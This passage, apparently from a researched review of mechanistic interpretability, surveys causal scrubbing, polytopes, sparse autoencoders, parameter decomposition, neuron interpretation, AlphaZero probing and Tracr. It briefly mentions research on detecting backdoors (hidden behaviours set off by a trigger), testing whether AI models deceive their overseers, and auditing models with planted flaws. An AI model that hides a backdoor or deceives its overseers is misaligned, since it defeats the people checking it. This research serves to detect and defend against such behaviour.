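4. The researcher does this for every part, from the output back to the input, repeats it over many inputs, and measures the model's loss, a number that is higher the worse its predictions are.

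Replacing an activation with zero or an average can give the model a value that never occurs in normal use. Using an activation from another real input avoids this problem and removes only the activation's connection to the current input.

The result is usually given as the share of loss recovered:

share recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model).

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_baseline is the loss when the part under study, or the whole model, gets the wrong input altogether.

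Suppose a network labels short film reviews as positive or negative and never makes a mistake. Half the reviews contain "good" and half "bad", and in one out of five of each kind the word "not" comes first. Someone claims that the network looks only at the adjective. Part A does detect the adjective, but part B detects "not". Under the claim B is unimportant, so A's activation comes from another review with the same adjective, and B's comes from a random review. The label is wrong whenever just one of the original review and the random one contains "not", which happens in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. If the labels were shuffled, half would be wrong. Counting mistakes as the loss, the share recovered is

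(0.50 − 0.32) / (0.50 − 0) = 36%.

This score is harsh, given that the adjective alone gives the right label for 80% of reviews. If the researcher adds that B detects "not", every swap must also be consistent with that claim, and the share rises to 100%.

Redwood applied causal scrubbing to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the model's loss on text where induction is likely to help rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when its induction heads got their input from unrelated text. The standard account of induction heads therefore had to explain this increase of 0.053. Redwood tested the account's three claims separately and then together.

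| Claim about the induction head | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| What it copies depends only on the token at that position | 90% |
| It recognises that position only by the token just before it | 79% |
| It searches using only the current token | 51% |
| All three | 35% |

Redwood then allowed the head to match up to three consecutive tokens instead of one, and accounted for several other first-layer heads. These and a few smaller changes raised the share to 86%, but the explanation was no longer simple. Induction heads in this model do roughly what Anthropic described, but they also do much that it didn't describe.

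The circuit for identifying indirect objects did worse than its earlier score of 87% suggested. Variengien, who had helped find it, kept the connections it specified, let the MLPs pass on any information, and scrambled the rest. The model kept about half of its lead for the correct name. When he also restricted the routes through the MLPs, it kept 22%.

Redwood's explanation of a tiny network that checks whether brackets balance recovered 72%, which may overstate how good the explanation was. The scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.57 that a program would get by ignoring the brackets and always giving the overall proportion of balanced sequences. Redwood argued that the network is very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss.

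### What a score can and cannot show

A low score counts against an explanation, because the swaps should have been harmless if it were true, but a high score doesn't prove it. Swaps can leave the average error unchanged even when the explanation is false. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example. A program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, and then adds 2 by mistake, so it is always wrong by 2. Someone claims that it ignores the last entry. Swapping that entry at random makes the error 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest. The average is still 2, so the false claim scores 100%, although the errors in individual cases would show that it is wrong.

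A wrong explanation can pass the test in other ways. If all reviews containing the word "good", and no others, ended in an exclamation mark, the test could not distinguish a detector of the word from a detector of the mark. An explanation can also score better by leaving out parts of the model that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. As a remedy, Redwood proposed letting an opponent add details to the explanation wherever they would lower its score most.

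Middling scores are harder to interpret. Some readers thought the method set too high a bar, since an explanation can be useful without naming every influence. One of the method's creators replied in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls* that people who claim a model has a certain structure are committed to what that claim predicts. But a few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, who had led the work on causal scrubbing, wrote under Redwood Research's post that he did not really know what the numbers meant. He thought explanations with such scores could plausibly be either good enough for safety work or nearly useless.

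Few people took up the method. Shlegeris thought this was partly because it is tedious to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. But another researcher, who applied a home-made version to small networks trained on modular arithmetic, reported that the published explanation held up quite well.

### Why Redwood lost confidence

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe late 2022 as the turning point. They had applied causal scrubbing to explanations that they and others had believed, and the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris recalls that this "kind of shook us a little".

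Ryan Greenblatt had meanwhile come to a similar view through a study that Redwood never published. He wanted to know how small language models, with two to four layers, decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He picked this question because of its effect on the model's loss rather than because it looked easy. The choice accounts for a relatively large part of the total loss, so anything that helps with it even slightly will have some influence.

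Greenblatt rewrote the models so that their preference for one word over the other became a sum of terms. The first-order terms gave the effect of each earlier word alone, the second-order terms corrected for pairs of words, and so on. He then read a very large amount of web text to see what each term responded to, and found many small heuristics. One gave more weight to a word if it had a capital letter, and others subtracted part of what the simpler terms had added. The MLPs contributed still more heuristics. He found no easy way to write all this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's behaviour except by training another model.

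This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than the scrubbing results. Nobody outside Redwood can check it, and Greenblatt says he has forgotten many of the details. He also built unusual models to make the sums easier, and now doubts that splitting a model into such terms was the right approach.

In December 2022 Redwood was running REMIX, a training programme in mechanistic interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris grew increasingly sceptical that the subject deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and Greenblatt also listed the problems that people could solve only by looking inside a model. For most of them, the best first project did not involve an explanation that a person could understand. When Redwood tried to detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), simple methods worked better than the more complicated ones inspired by causal scrubbing.

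Greenblatt says they also felt misled by the literature, which had given them the impression that these models were better understood than they were. He allows that they may not have read it carefully enough, and there is some support for that. Redwood described its induction experiment to some of the Anthropic researchers who had written about these heads and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right, so they apparently never thought the simple account was complete.

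In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give an advantage, then turned to other safety research.

### Are the easy cases typical?

Redwood's researchers had called their work on indirect objects "streetlight interpretability", because they chose a task with a clear rule that they expected to be able to explain. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think the choice of task is only part of the problem, because researchers also tend to divide a model in whatever way makes some of the parts easy to understand, and then explain those parts. A researcher may find that changing one part changes the model's answer, and conclude that this part explains how the model finds the answer. But it may be one mechanism out of hundreds, and papers often don't report how much of the effect it accounts for.

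Shlegeris also doubts that there is a tidy level at which to describe neural networks. Biologists can talk about proteins because a protein's parts are attached to each other, and so interact with each other far more than with anything else in the cell. He thinks neural networks have no comparable groups of parts. Training doesn't have to produce them, so every description above the level of the raw arithmetic may lose a lot.

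Nanda answered some of this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate with the two of them in late 2023. He agreed that the work was not yet useful in practice but argued that a young field can improve. He also pointed out that models might have been completely incomprehensible, yet researchers keep finding parts they can understand, such as induction heads and neurons that respond to French. He suggested that much of what researchers still could not explain might come from superposition, in which case better tools could help explain it. The Redwood side accepted that this position was coherent but said it was a bet on future tools and needed its own argument, because the existing results did not support it. Anthropic's later dictionaries and graphs were tools of this kind, and they have explained only part of what was unclear.

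The sharpest disagreement was over how much of a model an explanation has to cover. Redwood's side argued that, measured from a baseline model with its outputs replaced by averages, GPT-2 small already closes most of the gap to GPT-4's loss. By their rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe something no better than GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could leave out everything that makes the stronger model dangerous, so they wanted about 99%. Nanda's best example of a well-explained attention head recovered 77%, or 30 to 40% under a stricter version of the explanation.

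Nanda doubted that 99% was necessary or even achievable. Swapping activations disturbs a model in ways that have nothing to do with the explanation, and the gap between two models may come from a few crucial abilities that a researcher could study directly. But he conceded that enumerative safety would need something like 99.9%. Redwood's argument is strong against that plan and other attempts to certify a model as safe, but weaker against attempts to explain why a model did one particular thing.

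All of Redwood's evidence came from small models, so it may be misleading about larger ones. GPT-2 small's rule about repeated names is a poor substitute for understanding who gave what to whom, and a reader of *Some lessons learned* wondered whether larger models have a better rule or just more bad ones. Greenblatt accepts that his results may not fully carry over, but he expects larger models to be mostly no easier to explain.

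More recent work partly supports both sides. Greenblatt notes that in Anthropic's exercises with planted flaws, noticing that a single telling feature was active was enough. Partial understanding was therefore useful, as Nanda had said it could be. But nobody needed a detailed account of how the model worked, and Greenblatt suspects that much simpler tools would have done as well.

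## Conjecture, Apollo Research and Goodfire: the search for the right unit of description

Redwood could only test explanations in terms of parts that someone had already chosen, usually attention heads. Shlegeris came to doubt that networks have natural parts at all. The interpretability team at Conjecture started in 2022 with the more hopeful suspicion that the parts exist but researchers were looking for the wrong ones. Lee Sharkey, who led the team with Sid Black and Beren Millidge, has worked on the question ever since, later at Apollo Research, which he co-founded, and then at Goodfire. He and his colleagues have tried several units of description.

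According to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the company formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. Outside critics date its founding to late 2021. In its first large interpretability project, Conjecture questioned the assumption, shared by most of the field, that a feature is a direction.

### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) showed that scaling up an activation without changing its direction can fail to give more of the same feature, as would be expected if features were directions. Scaling up the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in one layer of InceptionV1 changed the network's classification to cheetah. The direction in that layer stayed the same, but the directions in later layers changed. In these experiments, the new classification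 was often, but not always, related to the original.

This happens because a ReLU neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output changes in a straight line with its input. When a neuron switches, a different straight-line rule applies. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions called polytopes, each with its own rule.

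Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), output = a + b.

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Where this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | 2x₁ − 1 |

At the point (0.4, 0.2) only b is on, and the output is 0.2. Doubling both inputs gives (0.8, 0.4), which lies in the same direction, but now a is on as well. The output triples to 0.6, and small changes in x₂ no longer affect it.

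Two neurons make at most four regions, but the number grows exponentially as a network gets larger, so Black and colleagues worked with codes instead of individual regions. A region's code has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, so the regions in the table have the codes 00, 10, 01 and 11. Regions on either side of a boundary differ in one digit and usually treat their inputs in similar ways. The team proposed that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar rules.

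The team first predicted that small regions would each have one meaning, even where a direction has several. They grouped similar activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, and most groups had one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping by the codes alone also worked, producing one group with "http" and "https" and another with words for patients in medical trials. These results are weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because almost any network treats very similar activations alike. Most of the directions the team found with a standard method also had a single meaning.

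They also expected a network to put more boundaries between things it has to distinguish. To test this in InceptionV1, they counted the digits that differed between two images' codes and divided by the distance between the images' activations. The result was higher for images from different classes than for images from the same class. This difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

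The evidence for the last prediction was weaker. If boundaries mark where a direction's meaning changes, scaling an activation should change the network's answer where boundaries are dense. When the team scaled activations down, they found a dense zone about halfway to zero. But when they scaled activations up, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries.

Black and colleagues themselves raised the main objection, which is that if networks represent most things linearly, directions already describe them well and polytopes add a lot of complexity for little gain. Unlike a direction, which has the same meaning everywhere, a polytope has a rule that holds only inside it. The team also had no way to break a polytope description into features to study one at a time. Transformers were harder still to describe this way, because attention multiplies activations from different positions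 and many language models use neurons that switch on gradually, which blurs the boundaries between polytopes.

The argument for persisting was that even a complete list of directions doesn't show how features interfere with one another. When features share neurons, each combination interferes differently, and it is hard to predict which neurons will be active without doing the calculation. The pentagon in Anthropic's toy model is a small example, since two features present together can make the network output a third that is absent from the input.

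By November 2022 Conjecture considered the practical usefulness of polytopes "negligible". It measured progress in interpretability by whether a result lets people do something they could not do before, and the polytope work did not. It also thought the team had spent too long polishing the paper.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team then went back to directions and looked for a better way to find them. In December 2022 it published interim results on sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic later used to extract millions of features from Claude.

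If features share neurons, a layer's activations should be a sum of a few features from a much longer list. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list. Given an activation x, it computes

c = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_J d_J.

Each d is a direction of length one and stands for a possible feature. Each c is the strength at which that feature is present. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make the following small on average, leaving aside constant factors:

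‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_J).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by α. Suppose a real feature sets two neurons to 1 each. The autoencoder can represent this as one diagonal direction at strength 1.41, or as two directions, one per neuron, at strength 1 each. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty is 1.41α with one direction and 2α with two, so training favours the representation with fewer features.

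The penalty also makes features come out weaker than they are. If one feature is present at strength s, the total loss is lowest when c is s − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.2, a feature at strength 1 comes out at 0.9, and a feature at strength 0.05 comes out at zero.

This method might not find the features a network really uses, because many different lists of features can rebuild the same activations. To test this, the team made artificial activations whose true features it knew. It chose 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and added up about five at a time, at random strengths. For each true direction, it then looked for the closest one the autoencoder had learned.

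The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely as long as the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong, and the strongest penalty that worked was nearly ten times the weakest. Recovery was only slightly worse when the list was up to eight times as long as the true one. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations well but found the wrong features, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the list is right.

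The true features of a real model are unknown, so the team relied on indirect signs of good settings that they had worked out from the artificial data. These signs looked different in a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Two lists of different lengths should largely agree if both contain the true features, but their average similarity never exceeded about 0.4, where 1 would mean that every feature in the shorter list had an exact match in the longer one. Even a list of about 100,000 features had no unused entries. Taken at face value, this meant over 400 features for each of the 256 dimensions of the model's residual stream, though the team called the evidence very weak. The artificial data had only two features per dimension, which made it a much easier case.

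The report came out this early so that others could use the method. A researcher at Anthropic replied that the company had been doing very similar work.

### From Conjecture to Apollo

Conjecture did not continue the work for long. In a retrospective three weeks before the autoencoder report, the company had concluded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people intend. Money was limited, so it decided to focus on one research agenda and build products.

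The autoencoder results gave Conjecture little reason to favor interpretability. The team thought that extracting all the features of a large model might cost more than training it, and that building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive. In early 2023 Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation", building AI systems out of steps that people can follow instead of deciphering opaque systems afterwards.

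The worry about cost was reasonable for an exhaustive list of features, and Anthropic's dictionaries are still incomplete. But within 18 months Anthropic showed that a partial list could be more useful than this worry suggested.

Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research in 2023. Apollo is best known for testing whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them, but it also had an interpretability team, which included Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq. In 2024 the team trained autoencoders to preserve a model's final output instead of its activations, so the autoencoders would learn features the model actually uses.

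### Do the features belong to the model?

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough test of Sharkey's method on language models. The group, which was mostly independent and had Sharkey's help, applied the method to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

Cunningham and colleagues scored thousands of features by having GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and write a description of it. Another language model then used the description to predict how active the feature would be in other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11. On average, the features scored well above single entries in the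 model's activation vectors, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues thought their method for finding features might work less well there, or that GPT-4 might be worse at describing features that are best explained by their effect on the output.

They also intervened on the model while it performed the task of identifying the indirect object. They replaced features one by one with their values from a sentence about a different person, and counted how many replacements it took to move the model's prediction towards the other name. This took fewer replacements with the autoencoder's features than with the components from a standard method. In another test, they removed a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. This mainly lowered the score of "s" as the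 next token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words such as "let's".

The interventions mattered more than the scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar average and spread, so the models had learned nothing. They then asked a language model to judge whether the words marked in a passage matched a feature's description.

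In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the features of the random versions scored about as well as those of the trained one. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were often similar too. As a check, the researchers gave the trained model a fresh random input for every word, and the score fell almost to chance. In smaller models the random versions scored lower, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that the scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

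Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself consists of many features that are each rarely present, and that even a random network preserves some of this structure. Features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The scores did not capture this difference.

A good score therefore shows that someone can describe what activates a feature, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it. The result doesn't undermine the experiments that change a model's output, but it weakens claims that rest on average scores alone. It also makes comparison with a random network an obvious check for any other unit of description.

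### Goodfire and the move to weights

By 2026 Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq were all at Goodfire, an American interpretability startup. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, described techniques to understand, audit and edit networks feature by feature, including work on a DNA model from the Arc Institute, in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*.

Goodfire started with autoencoders. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes automatically labelling features in Meta's open model and adjusting them to change what the model wrote, while trying to minimise damage to the model's abilities. By mid-2026 Goodfire was also publishing on ways to inspect training data, predict rare failures and steer models along curved shapes in their activations.

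Sharkey's group took a different approach, parameter decomposition, which it had begun at Apollo. An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the weights produced them. Anthropic's circuit tracing addresses this by using a substitute model, while parameter decomposition splits up the original model's weights.

The basic piece has the form u vᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. It measures how much of direction v is in the input and writes that amount of direction u to the output. If v stood for "Texas" and u for "Austin", for instance, the piece would add "Austin" whenever "Texas" was present. A weight matrix W then becomes

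W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

A matrix can be split like this in countless ways. The group looks for a split in which any given input needs only a few pieces and removing any combination of the others leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The condition covers any combination because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would miss that the model uses them. Removing only one of them would change the score and reveal this.

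Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the split as follows.

1. A helper network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each position in the text.
2. The researchers multiply each piece by a number between its g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, while a piece with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish.
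3. They choose some of these numbers at random, and others by searching for the combination that does most damage.
4. Training adjusts the pieces and the helper network so that the model's predictions stay close to the original ones, while as few pieces as possible count as important.

An extra penalty discourages pieces that are needed on many inputs, since such a piece may combine several unrelated computations. The principle resembles Redwood's causal scrubbing, in which a researcher should be able to tamper with the parts that are unimportant according to the explanation without affecting the result. Causal scrubbing tests a finished explanation, whereas here the test helps to produce the explanation.

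The first version, in 2025, worked on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. A second version that year scaled better, and other researchers used it on a toy model of induction and a single layer of GPT-2 small. The 2026 version added the search for the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back. The 24 matrices they decomposed split into about 10,000 pieces that were needed at least once. On average, 205 of these pieces, or about 2%, were needed at each position.

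The researchers measured the model's loss under different treatments to see how much of the model the pieces capture. They also identified the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss.

| Treatment | Loss | Equivalent point in the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces shrunk at random within the limits | 2.84 | 27% |
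| Pieces shrunk as far as the limits allow | 2.99 | 9% |

If the importances were exactly right, every row would match the first. In practice, keeping only what the method identifies as important leaves a model about as good as the original was after a tenth of its training. That is still respectable for a description of almost the whole model. Replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature OpenAI autoencoder gave a similar figure, though the two models are too different for an exact comparison.

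Resistance to deliberate damage was limited. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of pieces to remove, the model's text still made some sense, but after 160 steps its predictions were unrelated to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance isn't necessarily desirable, but the claim that any combination of unneeded pieces can be removed is only roughly true of this model.

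The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features in substitute models like those Anthropic uses. They also gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of parts in use, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both kinds of method for the same goal. The clearer gain is in attention, which has been hard to analyse with the methods that work on MLPs. Many pieces spread over several heads, and one pair works together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

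Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected. Conjecture used to judge a result by whether it let people do something new. By that standard, this is a better start than the work on polytopes, though it is one edit to a very small model.

The method may also extend to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use activations to help choose among the many possible ways of splitting the weights. They tie each piece to the activation features it reads or writes, which brings back features that the method was meant to replace. They also train each piece on the output of its matrix instead of the whole model's output. These changes let them apply the idea to Qwen-3-8B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Goodfire's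 test model, and recover mechanisms behind the indirect-object task.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argued that the search for a new unit had been largely unnecessary because most neurons already have one main meaning that researchers had failed to identify.

The main example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Olah and colleagues described as polysemantic in *Zoom In*. Cammarata now says that it detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann and the snail are especially useful examples because a proposed meaning should also predict what doesn't activate a neuron.

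When a neuron does respond to different things, Cammarata usually explains it by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy" and "do it yourself". Another, described in a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, seemed to respond to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali were also "pr" words.

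Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, his project interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

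Much of this depends on what counts as one meaning. thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting, but objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Earlier researchers counted more strictly, and one study cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. "Iy" and "do it yourself" could count as two patterns or as one meaning with an offshoot, but anyone trying to predict what the neuron will do needs to know about both. Running the same audit on a random network would show how often a determined observer can find one main role for untrained neurons. Cammarata describes the language-model figures as preliminary, with a technical paper still to come.

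Goodfire's two projects are both based on the view that researchers should study a network's own mechanisms instead of a trained imitation, but they differ on whether those mechanisms are already separate. Neurons have a practical advantage because finding them requires no training, and Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. But neurons exist only in the MLPs, so they don't explain attention, whereas parameter decomposition treats MLPs and attention the same way.

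The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed gives some evidence against neurons as the natural unit. A neuron's incoming weights could form one piece in their sense, and its outgoing weights another. If neurons were the best units, the method should have needed about two pieces for each of the model's 12,288 neurons. It found only about 10,000 pieces for all the weights, including attention, so many pieces must combine several neurons. However, Cammarata expects neurons to have narrower meanings in larger models, and nobody has yet published the same comparison for one.

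## DeepMind and OpenAI: small teams inside large laboratories

Conjecture and its successors could test a proposed unit of description only on artificial data and toy models, because nobody knew the right answer for a real network. DeepMind and OpenAI had few people working on interpretability in 2022, but both soon developed new ways to check results. DeepMind's researchers wrote software that builds transformers from known programs. Researchers at OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons of another, then scored the descriptions. By the end of 2025, researchers at the two laboratories disagreed about whether a full understanding of neural networks was still worth pursuing.

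### Who did the work in 2022

The record is limited mostly to author lists and contribution notes, which show who worked on a paper but not how many people worked on interpretability full-time.

At DeepMind, Thomas McGrath was one of the two lead authors on *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), a study of DeepMind's chess program. Several of his co-authors worked at Google Brain, then a separate group. McGrath also advised on the software for building transformers described in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). Vladimir Mikulik proposed that project and designed and developed it with David Lindner, János Kramár and Matthew Rahtz. One reader of Thomas and Eli's 2022 survey put DeepMind's whole alignment team at more than 20 people, but most of the projects the survey listed for it were on subjects other than mechanistic interpretability.

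At least two contributors to the Circuits articles, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, were still publishing on interpretability at OpenAI after Olah and others left. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) has ten authors, including both of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work. OpenAI seems to have published little about how its models work internally between the last Circuits article in April 2021 and this paper in May 2023, so it is hard to say what the team did in 2022.

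### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, so it is not very surprising when their neurons respond to wheels or dogs. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. If it had also formed human concepts, other capable networks probably would too.

The program combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an expected result for the game, and the search uses these to look ahead. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from the evaluation rules of the chess engine Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 more themselves.

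The network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. To find out whether a layer's activations z contain a concept, the researchers trained a probe,

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

by making the average of (g(z) − c)² plus a penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) as small as possible. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. This keeps the probe simple, which matters because a powerful probe might work out the concept by itself from the position of the pieces. The researchers trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

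r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different points in a million-step training run. This produced a map for each concept, showing where in the network and when in training a probe could read it. Each map includes two controls, because layer 0 is the board itself and step 0 is a network with random weights. Many later studies of autoencoders lacked the random-weights comparison. For many concepts, probes scored low on both controls, so a high score elsewhere on the map meant that training had made the concept easier to read.

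Many concepts were hard for probes to read until about training step 32,000. After that, probe scores rose quickly across the network's first ten layers and then levelled off. From step 64,000, probes after layer 10 predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75, meaning their squared error was less than a quarter of what always guessing the average would give. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network takes some account of the opponent's replies before any search begins. A second training run showed similar patterns across layers and training steps. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were never easy to read.

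The longer 2021 version of the paper by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues also examines the positions where a probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's evaluation. The probe was too favourable to White in 12 of these, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules don't need to account for such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end, but AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position halfway through an exchange.

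The study's main limitation is that a probe shows only that information is present. The network might use something that correlates with the concept, or might not use the concept at all. Testing a single concept by experiment is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding her king from attack, moving her out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly could put the network into a state that never occurs in play. The probing therefore doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability under the strict definition that Barez and colleagues use, which requires intervention. A later paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), instead looks for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

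### Tracr: a transformer with a known answer

Lindner and colleagues compared interpretability research to inventing a microscope without ever being able to point it at a familiar object. Their compiler, Tracr, gives researchers transformers whose workings they already know. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do, and Tracr turns it into the weights of a transformer that runs that program.

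One example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x".

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles it in six steps.

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations, here a test for "x" followed by an average.
2. It lists the values that each operation could produce.
3. It turns each operation into a component. The test becomes an MLP and the average an attention head.
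4. It assigns the components to layers, so that each result is ready before another component needs it.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has 14 numbers per position, 12 for the input and one for each of the two rows of results in the table. The attention head attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages their answers to "Is it an x?", which gives the fraction that are x. If an interpretability method gives a different explanation of what this model does, the method is wrong.

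A compiled model is tidier than a trained one because no two variables share directions. To make it more realistic, Lindner and colleagues kept the other weights fixed and trained a matrix to compress the 14 numbers into fewer. The model worked about as well with six numbers. With eight, the variables the model needed mostly kept their own directions, the entries for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, and less important variables shared directions, much as in Anthropic's toy models.

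In a second, less reassuring experiment, a compressed model still sorted numbers almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would be identical. The original used a separate direction for each possible place in the sorted list, while the compressed model apparently recorded the place as a single number. Even this restricted training had changed the computation, so the program was no longer an exact answer key.

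Lindner and colleagues called tests on models compiled with Tracr a minimum bar for interpretability methods. A method that fails these tests is suspect, but passing them doesn't show that it will work on a language model, which nobody could write as a RASP program. Other researchers soon used Tracr to test a method that finds circuits automatically.

In 2023, DeepMind researchers also tried circuit analysis on a large model, studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. According to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), this took months of intensive work, and the components the team identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

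### GPT-4 describes GPT-2's neurons

OpenAI's safety plan relied on AI systems doing much of the safety research, and Bills and colleagues applied that idea to interpretability. Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders devised the first method for scoring the explanations. The team applied the approach to the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

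The score is essentially the correlation between a neuron's actual activations and those GPT-4 predicts from the neuron's description alone. Cunningham and colleagues, and later DeepMind's team, adopted this scoring method for autoencoder features.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a description of one neuron as responding to "movies, characters, and entertainment". The following example uses made-up numbers to show how such a neuron might be scored.

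| | Marvel | film | bored | Tuesday | Score |
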